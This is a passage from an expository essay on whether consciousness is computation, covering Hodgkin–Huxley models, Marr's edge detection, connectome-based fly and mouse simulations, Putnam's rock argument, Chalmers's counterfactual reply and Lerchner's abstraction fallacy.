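or 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in that fibre was 21.2 metres per second, so the calculation was about 11% too low. That is remarkably close, since they had not adjusted anything to make it fit.

The equations also gave roughly the right threshold. The smallest disturbance that set off a spike was about 6 millivolts in the calculation and 8 in the fibre. They reproduced the short period after a spike when the fibre cannot fire again, and even the spike that occurs when an experimenter switches off a current that had been holding the fibre further from its threshold. But the calculated spike was too sharp at its peak, which Hodgkin and Huxley attributed to the potassium current starting too early, and too much potassium crossed the membrane during each spike, which they could not satisfactorily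 explain.

### A warning from the inventors

After listing these successes, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They thought equations of a very different form could have described the voltage-clamp records just as well and would probably have predicted the spike just as well. They concluded only that fairly simple changes in how easily ions cross the membrane, in response to voltage, are enough to explain the behaviour they had calculated.

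A good fit had already misled Hodgkin and Huxley. They had supposed that a charged molecule carried each sodium ion across the membrane, and this agreed reasonably well with one set of measurements. But it also implied that a large outward current should come before the inward one, and they found no sign of it.

Biologists later discovered that ions cross the membrane through proteins called ion channels, which Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never mention, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025). The potassium channel turned out to have four similar parts that respond to voltage, which matches the fourth power in the equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley hadn't foreseen this. They had considered a fifth or sixth power, which might have fitted the slow start of the potassium current better, and decided that the improvement wasn't worth the trouble. The equations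 are now good evidence about mechanism only because experiments on the channels themselves support part of it.

The equations also describe only short-term events in a fibre removed from a squid. They include no process that pumps the ions back, so a fibre that obeyed them would gradually run down. The model treats the impulse as purely electrical, but a real impulse also makes the fibre swell very slightly and gives off a little heat. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* (2019) questions the common belief that the model is complete and accurate. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* (2024) treats the electrical account as one of two incompatible approaches that have both advanced the field.

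These omissions matter little for predicting when a neuron fires, but they might matter if experience depends on more than firing, as Seth thinks.

### Marr's edge detector

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe a squid's nerve, but nobody thinks the nerve solves them. Marr made the stronger claim that some cells in the retina compute a particular mathematical function, which helps the brain find edges.

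*Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980) starts from the task of finding changes in the light reaching the eye, which occur where one object ends and another begins, where a shadow falls, or where a surface changes colour. Some of these changes are sharp and others gradual, so Marr and Hildreth proposed blurring the image by different amounts and looking for changes in each version separately. They blurred it by averaging each point with its neighbours, using weights that follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, *G*, which gives the best compromise between removing fine detail and keeping each average local.

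At an edge, brightness climbs steeply, so its rate of change reaches a peak. The rate of change of *that* rate, the second derivative, passes through zero at the same place. To find edges at any angle with one operation, Marr and Hildreth used the Laplacian, ∇², which adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Blurring and differentiating together amount to applying a single set of weights, the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

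∇²*G*(*r*) = −(1/π*σ*⁴) (1 − *r*²/2*σ*²) e^(−*r*²/2*σ*²).

Here *r* is the distance from the centre of the patch and *σ* sets the amount of blur. To get the output at any point, we multiply the light level at each surrounding point by its weight and add up the results. The weights have one sign near the centre and the opposite sign in a ring around it.

In one dimension, and without the blurring, the weights −1, 2, −1 have much the same effect. If a row of six points has light levels 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, the response at the third point is (−1 × 10) + (2 × 10) + (−1 × 50) = −40. The end points have no response because each lacks a neighbour.

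| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Response | none | 0 | −40 | 40 | 0 | none |

The response is zero wherever the light is uniform and changes sign at the edge. Adding 100 to every light level would not change the responses. But the method is sensitive to noise, which is one reason to blur the image first. If noise raised the second light level from 10 to 13, it would produce a response of 6 where there is no edge.

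Physiologists had known since the 1950s that many retinal ganglion cells have a similar arrangement. Light on a small round patch of the retina excites an "on-centre" cell, and light on the surrounding ring inhibits it. An "off-centre" cell responds the other way round. A cell cannot fire a negative number of spikes, so Marr proposed that on-centre cells carry the positive values of the function and off-centre cells the negative ones. In the example, an on-centre cell would fire at point 4 and an off-centre cell at point 3. The predicted responses to an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar agreed well in shape with published recordings.

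### How the retina differs from the function

In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff lists three idealisations in Marr's model. The table compares them with what happens in a retina and adds a fourth.

| In the model | In a retina |
|---|---|
| The light forms a smooth image without noise | Separate rods and cones sample the light, photons arrive at random, and rhodopsin sometimes reacts without one |
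| The weighted sum covers an infinite area | Each ganglion cell receives signals from a limited patch |
| The result is infinitely precise | A cell sends a whole number of spikes, which varies when the same stimulus appears again |
| Doubling the light doubles the response | Cells become less sensitive as the light gets brighter |

The loss of precision is large. If a cell can fire at most 200 times a second, it sends between 0 and 20 spikes in a tenth of a second. The spike count can therefore take only 21 values, whereas the function can take infinitely many.

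Marr and Hildreth noted that their account of the next stage, in which cortical cells combine the retina's signals, left out the preference many of those cells have for movement in one direction. Some retinal ganglion cells also have this preference, and a function that treats all directions alike cannot describe them.

### Does the retina compute it?

Marr held the literal reading, that ganglion cells really do compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Kirchhoff rejects this in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) because he thinks it confuses a model with the thing being modeled. He points out that physicists use the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas molecules exert no forces on one another, without concluding that this is true of real molecules. Likewise, a neuroscientist can use Marr's function to model the retina without concluding that the retina computes it.

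Egan defends a less demanding idea of computing, in which a physical system can compute a function if its causal organisation maps onto that function over a sufficient range of inputs. The states of the cells stand for the function's inputs and outputs, and the cells move between states as the function requires. Noise and limited precision do not prevent this. Kirchhoff objected that being interpretable as computing something is not the same as computing it. Egan asked what more anyone could want, writing that "we can't somehow force the mathematics into the world."

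Kirchhoff is right that no retina computes the exact function. But this doesn't show that retinas compute nothing, because the example with six light levels needed neither an infinite area nor infinite precision. A cell that roughly subtracts the light around a patch from the light on it could be computing a finite, imprecise version of Marr's function.

It is hard to tell which of several similar functions the cells compute. Physiologists had already described the cells' responses as the difference between a narrow Gaussian and a wider one. When the wider Gaussian is about 1.6 times as wide, the result is almost indistinguishable from Marr's function, the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Recordings from real cells are so noisy that they could hardly favour one formula over the other. The evidence that these cells respond to local differences in light is therefore much stronger than the evidence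 that they compute Marr's function. Hodgkin and Huxley had similarly cautioned that the success of their equations was not evidence for the particular mechanism they had in mind.

### The brain as a simplified machine

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that models of this kind work by analogy. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) describes three ways scientists simplify the brain. They write equations that keep a few measurable quantities, study parts in isolation, and compare the brain to something they understand better, such as a computer. The comparison lets them ignore most of a neuron's biology and concentrate on inputs, outputs and the steps between them. This makes it useful, but its usefulness is not evidence that the ignored biology does nothing.

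Chirimuuta's main historical warning is the reflex theory, which many physiologists accepted in the early twentieth century. They thought that all behaviour consisted of simple reflexes, such as the knee jerk, joined together. Charles Sherrington studied reflexes in cats and dogs after removing the cerebral cortex or the whole head, so that signals from higher up could not interfere. The theory fitted best in animals that experimenters had prepared in such ways. It treated reflexes as fixed units, but Sherrington himself noticed that the area of skin from which he could produce a given reflex shifted with the animal's posture.

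This shows that success under controlled conditions is weak evidence about a brain in its normal state, though not that models of vision make the same mistake. Chirimuuta also gives a more general reason for caution, based on a view she calls *haptic realism*, after the word for active touch. On this view, scientists learn about the brain by handling and reshaping it for practical purposes, so the regularities they find depend partly on what they have done to it. She concludes that a model can be very valuable without being literally true.

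The philosopher Mark Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees that computational models simplify but denies that this makes them mere analogies. Programmers describe what a computer does using the steps of a program that a person can read. The machine carries out different steps, because a compiler first rewrites the program, reordering some steps, removing others and replacing others with look-up tables, often until the result is incomprehensible. People still say that the computer runs the program. If an idealised description can be literally true of a computer or a pocket calculator, it could be literally true of a brain.

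Chirimuuta accepts that idealisation alone does not settle the matter. She replies that engineers build computers to match their descriptions, whereas nobody built the brain to match one. Engineers also keep a computer's program independent of its materials, but in living things structure and function usually depend on each other. Sprevak answers that evolution might do what engineers do, since animals survive by solving problems such as finding food and avoiding danger, and some of those problems are computational.

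Sprevak's answer makes it plausible that brains compute something, but it doesn't show that they compute what a given model specifies. Chirimuuta acknowledges that her reply concerns digital computers and that the brain may be much more like an analogue computer, which computes with continuously varying physical quantities. A retina that subtracts one light level from another by letting one signal weaken the other would be a natural example. In a review, *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted*, the philosopher Burnston (2024) complains that the book hardly considers analogue computation, although many neuroscientists now describe the changing activity of whole populations of neurons as computation. He also finds Chirimuuta's outright denial that the brain is a computer inconsistent with her view that every scientific description depends on some simplifying framework.

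If Chirimuuta is right, computational functionalists lose one of their best arguments, which is that computational models of perception work. They could still be right that a percept is a computation, but they would need another reason to think so.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that different equations could produce the same spike. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder found that a whole circuit could also produce similar activity with different parameters. They studied the neurons that move part of a lobster's stomach, where three groups of cells fire in a fixed order and the cycle repeats about once a second. They built a model with three cells, each with several ionic currents of the Hodgkin–Huxley type, and simulated more than 20 million versions with different cell properties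 and connection strengths.

About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm whose timing fell within the range measured in real lobsters. Their rhythms were almost indistinguishable, but a connection could be strong in one version and weak in another, and the balance of currents within a cell could differ greatly. Marder's laboratory later found similar variation in real crabs, where the amount of a given current in the same identified neuron varied between animals by a factor of two to four.

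A scientist who has recorded only the rhythm therefore cannot work out which circuit produced it. Circuits that match in one test may also differ in another. For example, crabs whose stomach rhythms look alike at ordinary temperatures lose the rhythm in different ways when the water becomes too warm. This is a reason to doubt that any single match between a model and a recording has identified the mechanism, and to prefer models that researchers have tested by disturbing the real system.

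By Polger and Shapiro's standard, these circuits probably aren't a good example of multiple realisability, and so aren't good evidence against the identity theory. They all have the same kinds of cells joined in the same pattern, and they differ in amounts, as corkscrews differ in the length of their handles. But some of the differences are large, and Polger and Shapiro's test requires a judgement about how much variation is ordinary. If percepts, like this rhythm, can arise from circuits with different values, the process that is the driver's seeing red may have to be defined broadly, by how the circuit behaves and not by the exact values of its parts. An identity theorist can accept that, though it moves the theory closer to functionalism.

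### Simulated flies

The problem of unknown parameters is much larger in a whole brain. In 2024 a consortium of laboratories published a wiring diagram, or *connectome*, of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A connectome shows which neurons connect and roughly how many contacts they make, but not how strongly or quickly each neuron responds.

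An early simulation, which *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes, had 20,089 neurons and about a million connections estimated from images of separate cells. Its makers used it to simulate a brain at rest. The model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections taken from the connectome. Its neurons are far simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's squid fibre. Each one adds up its inputs, and the total leaks away according to

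*τ* d*v*/d*t* = −(*v* − *v*_rest) + input,

where *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*_rest its resting value, and *τ* sets how fast the voltage drains back to rest. When *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *v* resets. The modellers supplied only the wiring and the neurotransmitter that each neuron releases, which tells them whether it excites or inhibits others.

When researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar or water in a simulation of the fly brain, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the nerves of the feeding muscles fire, which the researchers tested in living flies by switching on neurons with light. A similar simulation of touch identified the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

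These are good results for such a simple model, and they show that wiring explains a lot about short, well-defined reactions. But the model leaves out the shapes of the neurons, the differences between their ion channels, and the slow-acting chemicals that alter a fly's behaviour when it is hungry. It might fail to predict behaviour that depends on a fly's condition or what it has learned.

Other researchers add a guess about what a circuit is for. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, Mason McGill and colleagues in the United States and Germany built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and had it detect moving objects in videos. The activity of its simulated neurons agreed with recordings from flies watching movement. Together, the wiring and the task narrowed down the possibilities far more than either would have alone.

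In November 2026 the team presented a model with a simulated body, in which the nerve cord connects to each of 96 leg muscles and receives signals from thousands of bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that of a living fly making a similar movement. Activating the same neurons while it walked forwards made it turn. This result supports a point that many proponents of the biological view also make, that a brain's activity is hard to understand apart from the body it controls. Because the body was simulated, the result doesn't show that the body has to be alive.

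### Simulated mouse cortex

A mouse's cortex has many more neurons than a fly's whole brain, and researchers do not have a complete wiring diagram of it. In 2025 a group that included Tadashi Yamazaki in Japan and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Their model had about 9 million neurons, with branches and ionic currents, and 26 billion connections. Fugaku took about half a minute to simulate one second of activity. The simulation mainly demonstrated that such a calculation is possible, and it did not match a living mouse in detail. Its connections did not change with experience, and it omitted the chemicals that shift a brain between states such as sleep and alertness.

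A smaller model gives better evidence of how much detail matters. In 2020 Yazan Billeh, Arkhipov and other researchers at the Allen Institute published a simulation of a mouse's V1 with about 230,000 neurons. They built two versions with the same connections, one with branching dendrites and one that treated each neuron as a single point, much as the fly model does. The team adjusted both versions until they reproduced features of real recordings, such as how often different types of cell fire and how strongly those cells prefer movement in one direction. The two versions produced similar patterns of firing rates.

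This is close to Seth's proposed test of whether lower-level detail improves predictions. The result is only modest evidence that the details can be left out, because the team had tuned both versions to fit, and Prinz and her colleagues' work shows how easily different mechanisms can be tuned to the same result. The more detailed version also lacked the diffusing gases, active astrocytes and metabolism that Cao and Seth think might matter. To test their claim, researchers would have to add those processes to a model and see whether it then predicted something the simpler one got wrong.

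## Whether computation is in the neural tissue or in its description

Kirchhoff and Egan disagreed about whether retinal cells compute Marr's function or only behave in a way that people can describe with it. The same question arises for every neuron, and a computational functionalist has to answer it. If seeing red is a computation, whether the driver sees red depends on what the driver's brain computes, and that should not depend on how an onlooker describes the brain.

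### From physical states to abstract ones

*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation when the system carries that computation out. On the standard account, it requires a mapping, *f*, that assigns abstract states to physical ones so that physical changes mirror the rules. If the laws of physics take the system from state *p* to state *p*′, and the rules take abstract state *A* to *A*′, then we need

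*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′.

In a traffic signal, *p* might be a charge in one part of a chip and *p*′ a charge in another. If *f* maps *p* to "red" and *p*′ to "green", the chip follows the rule that red changes to green.

The account puts no limit on how we choose *f*, and the choice can change the computation. Bishop and Nasuto illustrate this with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. The gate puts out 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

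| Inputs | Output | If 5 volts means "true" | If 0 volts means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0, 5 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5, 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5, 5 | 5 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Suppose an electronic gate outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR, and nothing in the gate makes one reading better than the other.

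Relabelling cannot make the gate compute every logical function, though. "Exclusive or" is true when exactly one input is true, so it is true for two of the four input pairs and false for the other two. The gate gives the same output for three of the four pairs, so no assignment of "true" and "false" to its voltages makes it compute exclusive or. Bishop and Nasuto accept that more complex circuits have fewer consistent readings, but they hold that what a circuit computes still depends partly on the labels.

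### A program in a rock

Putnam, who had founded machine-table functionalism, turned against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). In an appendix he argued that every ordinary object implements every program of a simple kind, one with a finite number of states and no inputs. Take a program that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that someone leaves on a table from 12:00 to 12:04. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. His recipe then works as follows:

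1. Divide the time into four one-minute intervals.
2. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on.
3. Define physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and physical state *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄".
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, so under this mapping it has run the program. Putnam's example lasted seven minutes, but the length makes no difference. For a program that goes through A, B, C and then C again, we would define *a* as *s*₁, *b* as *s*₂, and *c* as "*s*₃ or *s*₄".

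A rock cannot take in questions and give answers, so Putnam made a weaker claim about programs with inputs and outputs. He argued that anything that produces the right outputs for its inputs implements every program that would produce the same outputs, whatever goes on inside it. If so, functionalism would be no better than behaviourism.

Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. He argued that under a suitable interpretation the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. In his view, computation is an interpretation people give to a physical system, not part of its physics.

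Bishop drew the consequence for consciousness in an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies":

1. Suppose that carrying out the right computation is enough for an experience.
2. For a limited time, any physical system open to its surroundings carries out any computation, under some mapping.
3. So rocks, clouds and rivers have experiences.
4. That is absurd, so carrying out the right computation is not enough.

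The argument should also trouble philosophers who believe that everything has a trace of experience. The recipe works for any program, so the rock on the table would have the driver's experience of red along with every other experience that a computation could produce.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's conditions for implementation were too weak. A program's rules cover every state it could be in, and a system that implements the program has to obey all of them. If the rules lead from state *a* to state *b*, the system would have to go into *b* from *a*, however it got to *a*. Putnam's rock fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have gone through different physical states, and Putnam's mapping gives no reason to expect that those would correspond to the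 right program states. The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the parts of the program that did not run, so at best it matches a single run.

Chalmers then found that his own test was easy to pass. A rock implements every program that takes no input if it contains a *clock*, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a *dial*, meaning any part that stays however someone sets it. The clock's states under one dial setting can stand for the program's actual run, and its states under other settings can stand for runs that did not happen. Chalmers concluded that these programs are too simple to describe a mind, because what a person does next depends on what happens to them.

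Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. One device might answer 0 to every number, while a second works out whether each number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it passes the test for implementing the second device's program, although it never checks whether a number is prime.

Chalmers's solution was to describe minds with programs whose states have many separate parts, as a brain's state consists of the states of its neurons. Each part of the program must correspond to its own physical region, and each region must change as the rules require, whatever combination of states the others are in. A system contrived to fit the description could meet these conditions only if every part kept a record of the whole system's history. With three parts, it would triple in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it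 would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original size. A rock does not grow like this, so it does not meet the conditions.

This is a good answer to Putnam and Searle, and it removes the second premise of Bishop's argument. Chalmers admits that his definition still lets in the impossibly large impostors, which he thinks it should exclude. He also admits that it may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory and do not keep each item in a fixed region.

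His answer also allows one object to implement several computations at once. Chalmers accepts that one object could therefore have two minds, as a powerful computer might if it ran two suitable programs. Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. If the driver's brain implements many computations, a functionalist needs a reason to say that one of them is the driver's experience and the others are not.

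### Functions and calculators

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini limits the mapping in a different way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises his view that a computing system is a mechanism that has a function and handles its internal states according to rules. The names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the mechanism determines which physical states count as the same digit by treating some states alike. If one spike peaks at 98 millivolts and another at 100, and the next neuron responds identically to both, they count as the same signal whether or not a scientist says so. A rock has no mechanism that treats *s*₁ and *s*₃ alike, so only Putnam's definition groups them together.

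Brains have no designer to give them functions, so Marcin Miłkowski, who defends a similar account, appeals to natural selection. On his account, a mechanism's function is to do whatever helped an animal's ancestors survive. Bishop and Nasuto object that selection favours useful mechanisms but does not give them a unique computational description. An evolved AND gate could still be described as an OR gate by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

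A functionalist can accept that one neuron can be described as computing different logical functions and deny that this matters. In McCulloch and Pitts's cold-touch net, the "cold" neuron fires only if two others have both just fired, which is an AND if firing counts as "true". If we call silence "true" instead, the rule becomes an OR, but the neuron still fires on the same occasions and has the same effects on the animal. The two descriptions state the same rule in different notations, so if the sensation of cold depends on the rule, it does not depend on which notation we use.

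Egan thinks even less is needed, only the right causal organisation. When someone enters 53 and 47 into a calculator, two physical states cause a third, which we read as 100. In the discussion after *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, she says that this organisation gives a device only the capacity to add, and that the device is actually adding when it receives inputs that can be read as numbers to be added. She argues against Kirchhoff that if calculators and laptops do not compute, nothing physical does. Kirchhoff replies that it matters little to him whether they do, because his argument concerns what scientists attribute to living things.

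Kirchhoff's objection that a device could be interpretable as adding without really adding is weaker than it sounds, because being interpretable does not require an interpreter. A key fits a lock even if nobody ever tries it. But the calculator is also interpretable as something other than an adder. Read every number *n* on its keys and display as 2ⁿ, and the same physical states become

2⁵³ × 2⁴⁷ = 2¹⁰⁰,

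so the calculator is now multiplying. Nothing in its circuits makes it an adder of ordinary numbers rather than a multiplier of powers of two. The circuits do fix the pattern that both readings share. That is enough for a functionalist who thinks that experience depends on such patterns. It is not enough for one who also wants the computation to fix what a state is *about*, such as a red light in the street.

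### Replaying a brain

Chalmers excludes the rock by appealing to what would have happened with other inputs. If he is right, a person's experience now depends partly on events that are not happening. Chalmers mentions that the philosopher Tim Maudlin found this hard to accept in 1989. Suppose someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a conscious system, and the connection would have mattered only if the input had been different. The block changes which program the system implements, but Maudlin thought it implausible that the block could change or remove the system's experience.

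Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses this idea to reply to Chalmers. He imagines a robot whose program gives it a vivid experience of a red square, which stays fixed in front of its camera. Engineers delete, one at a time, the branches the program would have followed if the robot had been looking at something else. The robot never uses these branches, so it goes through the same states as before and keeps reporting red. In the end it can go through only one fixed sequence of states. On Chalmers's view, the experience should have disappeared along the way, even though each deletion removed only an unused branch.

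Bishop modelled his argument on Chalmers's own argument about replacing neurons with chips, and it has the same weakness, because the robot would keep reporting red whether or not its experience changed. Bishop also needs a step to get from the clockwork robot to the rock. The robot's states still cause one another, whereas the rock's states match the program only because someone grouped them afterwards.

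In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum built a version in which nothing is deleted. They simulated a "visual cortex" of five neurons with two input cells. Green light switched on both input cells, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light switched on only one input cell, and a single neuron fired. They recorded the voltage of every neuron during green light, then played the recording back through a simulated version of Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage clamp, which injected current whenever a neuron's voltage departed from the recorded value.

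They tried the playback under three conditions:

- In darkness, the clamp supplied all the current that the missing light would have caused, and the neurons fired as they had for green.
- In red light, it supplied only the input that red did not provide, and they again fired as for green.
- In green light, the neurons were already doing what the recording prescribed, so the clamp injected no current at all.

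In green light the neurons make one another fire exactly as they would if the clamp were switched off. But with the clamp on, they could not have fired differently, because the clamp would have corrected any departure from the recording. The network no longer responds to colour, so by Chalmers's test it no longer carries out the same computation. If the original computation was enough for an experience of green, as Gidon and colleagues ask readers to suppose, then the clamp must have changed or abolished the experience without doing anything to the neurons.

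Five simulated neurons presumably see nothing, and the paper lets readers substitute any computation they prefer. The simulation only makes the thought experiment precise. A functionalist can respond in at least three ways.

One response is to deny that the clamp changes the computation. A glass packed in foam would not break if dropped, but it is still fragile, because the foam does not alter the glass. Likewise, the neurons keep their own dispositions even though the clamp would override them. Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the system, because the system would now respond differently to red light. Whether they are right depends on where the system ends, and a functionalist needs a principled way to decide that. This response also does not help with Bishop's robot, because deleting a branch alters the program itself.

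Another response is to accept the result. Integrated information theory already implies something similar, because it calculates Φ from all the states a network could enter rather than from what it is doing. According to Gidon and colleagues, a brain in which every neuron was silent could still have a high Φ, and an idle clamp would lower Φ sharply. This position is consistent, and the claim that doing nothing changes experience is less strange than it sounds, since wiring a device to every neuron is a physical change even if the device never acts.

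Functionalists could instead give up Chalmers's test and say that experience depends on how the parts of a system actually affect one another. An idle clamp or a deleted branch would then make no difference to experience, and the rock would still be excluded, because its parts do not affect one another in anything like the way neurons do. But following a rule seems to mean more than doing the right thing on one occasion, so these functionalists could keep the idea that organisation matters but may have to stop calling the organisation a computation.

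### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

All these replies assume that a physical system can have computational states without anyone's help. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, denies this. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that there can be no computation without a conscious being who has already sorted physical states into symbols:

1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, but a computation needs a finite set of symbols.
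2. Physics does not sort physical states into symbols. Someone has to assign them.
3. Assigning symbols requires concepts for the symbols to stand for.
4. A concept is what a subject extracts from many experiences, as the concept of red comes from many experiences of red. So only a conscious being has concepts.
5. So computation depends on consciousness.
6. So computation cannot be what produces consciousness.

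Lerchner calls the conscious being the *mapmaker*. The *abstraction fallacy* is mistaking the mapmaker's description for a property of the physical system itself. In his view, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can they make anything compute. He thinks functionalists are wrong to suppose that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness.

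The second step depends on a distinction that Lerchner thinks others have blurred. *Discretisation* occurs when a circuit settles into one of a few stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts, and he accepts that this is ordinary physics. *Alphabetisation* is the assignment of those states to symbols, such as 1 and 0. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit but makes no difference to the computation. Lerchner attributes this to the mapmaker's decision to treat both voltages as one symbol.

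His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Under one mapping from voltages to symbols, the series is a melody. Under others, it is the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. The physics is the same each time, so he concludes that the physics does not determine the computation. Against Piccinini, he allows that a mechanism can have stable states but insists that "the mapmaker must provide the alphabet".

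Lerchner allows that a machine might be conscious because of its physical make-up, but never because of its program. In his view, giving a computer cameras and limbs would not make it conscious, since engineers have already decided how the sensors' signals become numbers.

### Does the circuit need a mapmaker?

The melody example shows that nothing in a voltage makes it stand for a musical note. Ma and Kanai fully agree, and add that any theory on which experience depends on such labels is wrong. But they deny that the way a system's states divide into groups is also a matter of labeling. A grouping can be wrong about the system, whereas a label cannot, because calling a voltage "1" or "Tuesday" predicts nothing about what the circuit will do. If someone claims that 2.0 and 2.1 volts are different signals, an engineer can apply each to the next transistor and see whether it behaves differently.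 If it does not, the two voltages are equivalent in that circuit, and would be even if everyone forgot what the signals were for.

Lerchner anticipates this objection and answers that picking out any physical state as a "readout" already labels it. But scientists pick out states in every subject. People needed a unit such as the kilogram to state a mountain's mass, but the mountain had that mass before they invented the unit.

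An automatic door is another example. It opens when something approaches and closes a few seconds later unless something is still in the way. If people abandoned the building with the power on, the door would keep doing this for passing animals. Lerchner can agree and say that the door is just physics, and that only an observer would call it computing. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it weakens his conclusion, because functionalists can accept his usage and still say that experience depends on the kind of organisation the door has without an observer, though in a vastly more complex form. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that some readers will not want to call such a view computational.

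The mapmaker raises a harder problem for Lerchner. To avoid a little observer inside the head, he identifies the mapmaker with the whole living organism. He says the organism does not choose how to divide up its surroundings, because its metabolism filters them directly into discrete states. If so, at least one physical system sorts continuous quantities into distinct states without a prior mapmaker, and he needs to explain why a machine could not do the same. He answers that a program that learns to group similar items has only found a statistical cluster, which is not a concept unless an experience of the thing lies behind it. But the argument was supposed to decide whether a program could have such an experience.

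The order of events he describes also does not rule out functionalism. People had to be conscious before they could describe brains as computing, but they also had to digest food before they could describe digestion, and digestion does not depend on the description. If brains make maps, making them may itself be a computation, in the sense of an organised process that nobody needs to interpret.

Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a logic gate's symbols has no effect, because the gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold and not because anything hurts. A neuron, too, fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, so the same reasoning would imply that pain has no effect in a brain. Lerchner avoids this conclusion by holding that pain is a physical process there. A functionalist can say that pain is the organisation of such processes, and the point about thresholds does not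 show which view is right.

Lerchner is therefore right that labels cannot produce experience, but his argument does not apply to organisation that exists without them. Ma and Kanai propose two necessary conditions, though they do not claim to have shown that such organisation produces experience. The organisation must stay the same when we rename its parts, and those parts must affect one another in ways that interventions reveal. A strip of two metals that bends when heated passes much of this test, but it has only one changing quantity and so no parts that constrain each other. A recording fails, as does a table that lists an answer for every question. Ma and Kanai accept that a simulation of a brain might meet both conditions, which leaves the biological objection open.

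Part of the dispute is about the word "compute". Ruffini's *Consciousness Is Not Computation* argues against the claim in its title by defining the word very broadly. On his definition, one system computes another if simplified versions of the two change in exactly the same way. A computer that models the ocean computes the ocean, and the ocean also computes the computer. Since everything that changes over time then computes something, Ruffini asks which computations matter, and proposes those in which a system models its world, prefers some states to others and plans. This definition avoids an argument over terms, but it makes "the brain computes" nearly empty. It also leaves us to choose how to simplify each system, which is the old problem of choosing *f*.

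### What would settle the question

Experiments can show whether a division of neural states exists in the tissue or only in a model. Suppose a model treats any burst of ten to twelve spikes in a certain cell as one signal. An experimenter could produce bursts of ten, eleven and twelve spikes, with different timings, and observe the cells that receive them. If those cells respond alike every time, the tissue makes the division, but if each extra spike changes the response, the signal exists only in the model. Stimulating and silencing neurons are established techniques. Seth proposes the same kind of test on a larger scale, checking whether chemical detail improves predictions.

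Such experiments may not single out one computation, because researchers still have to decide where the system ends and which interventions to try. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different methods of finding the right level of detail can yield different levels for the same brain. If several divisions pass, the one that matters for seeing red should be the only one whose changes always go with changes in what people report seeing.

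The replay raises the question of whether experience depends only on what neurons do or also on what they could have done, and no subject's report could settle it. A person with an idle clamp on every neuron would press the same button and describe the same green light, because the same activity would move the same muscles. Evidence could come only indirectly, from a theory supported by cases where reports do vary. Global neuronal workspace theory, if it concerns only the spread of activity, implies that the person still sees green, while integrated information theory implies that the person sees much less or nothing.

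## Whether a formal language can express what the nervous system does

Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether the brain computes, but most assume that someone could in principle write down what it does. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers, suspected that the shortest description of some of the brain's abilities might be the brain itself.

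### The simplest description of a likeness

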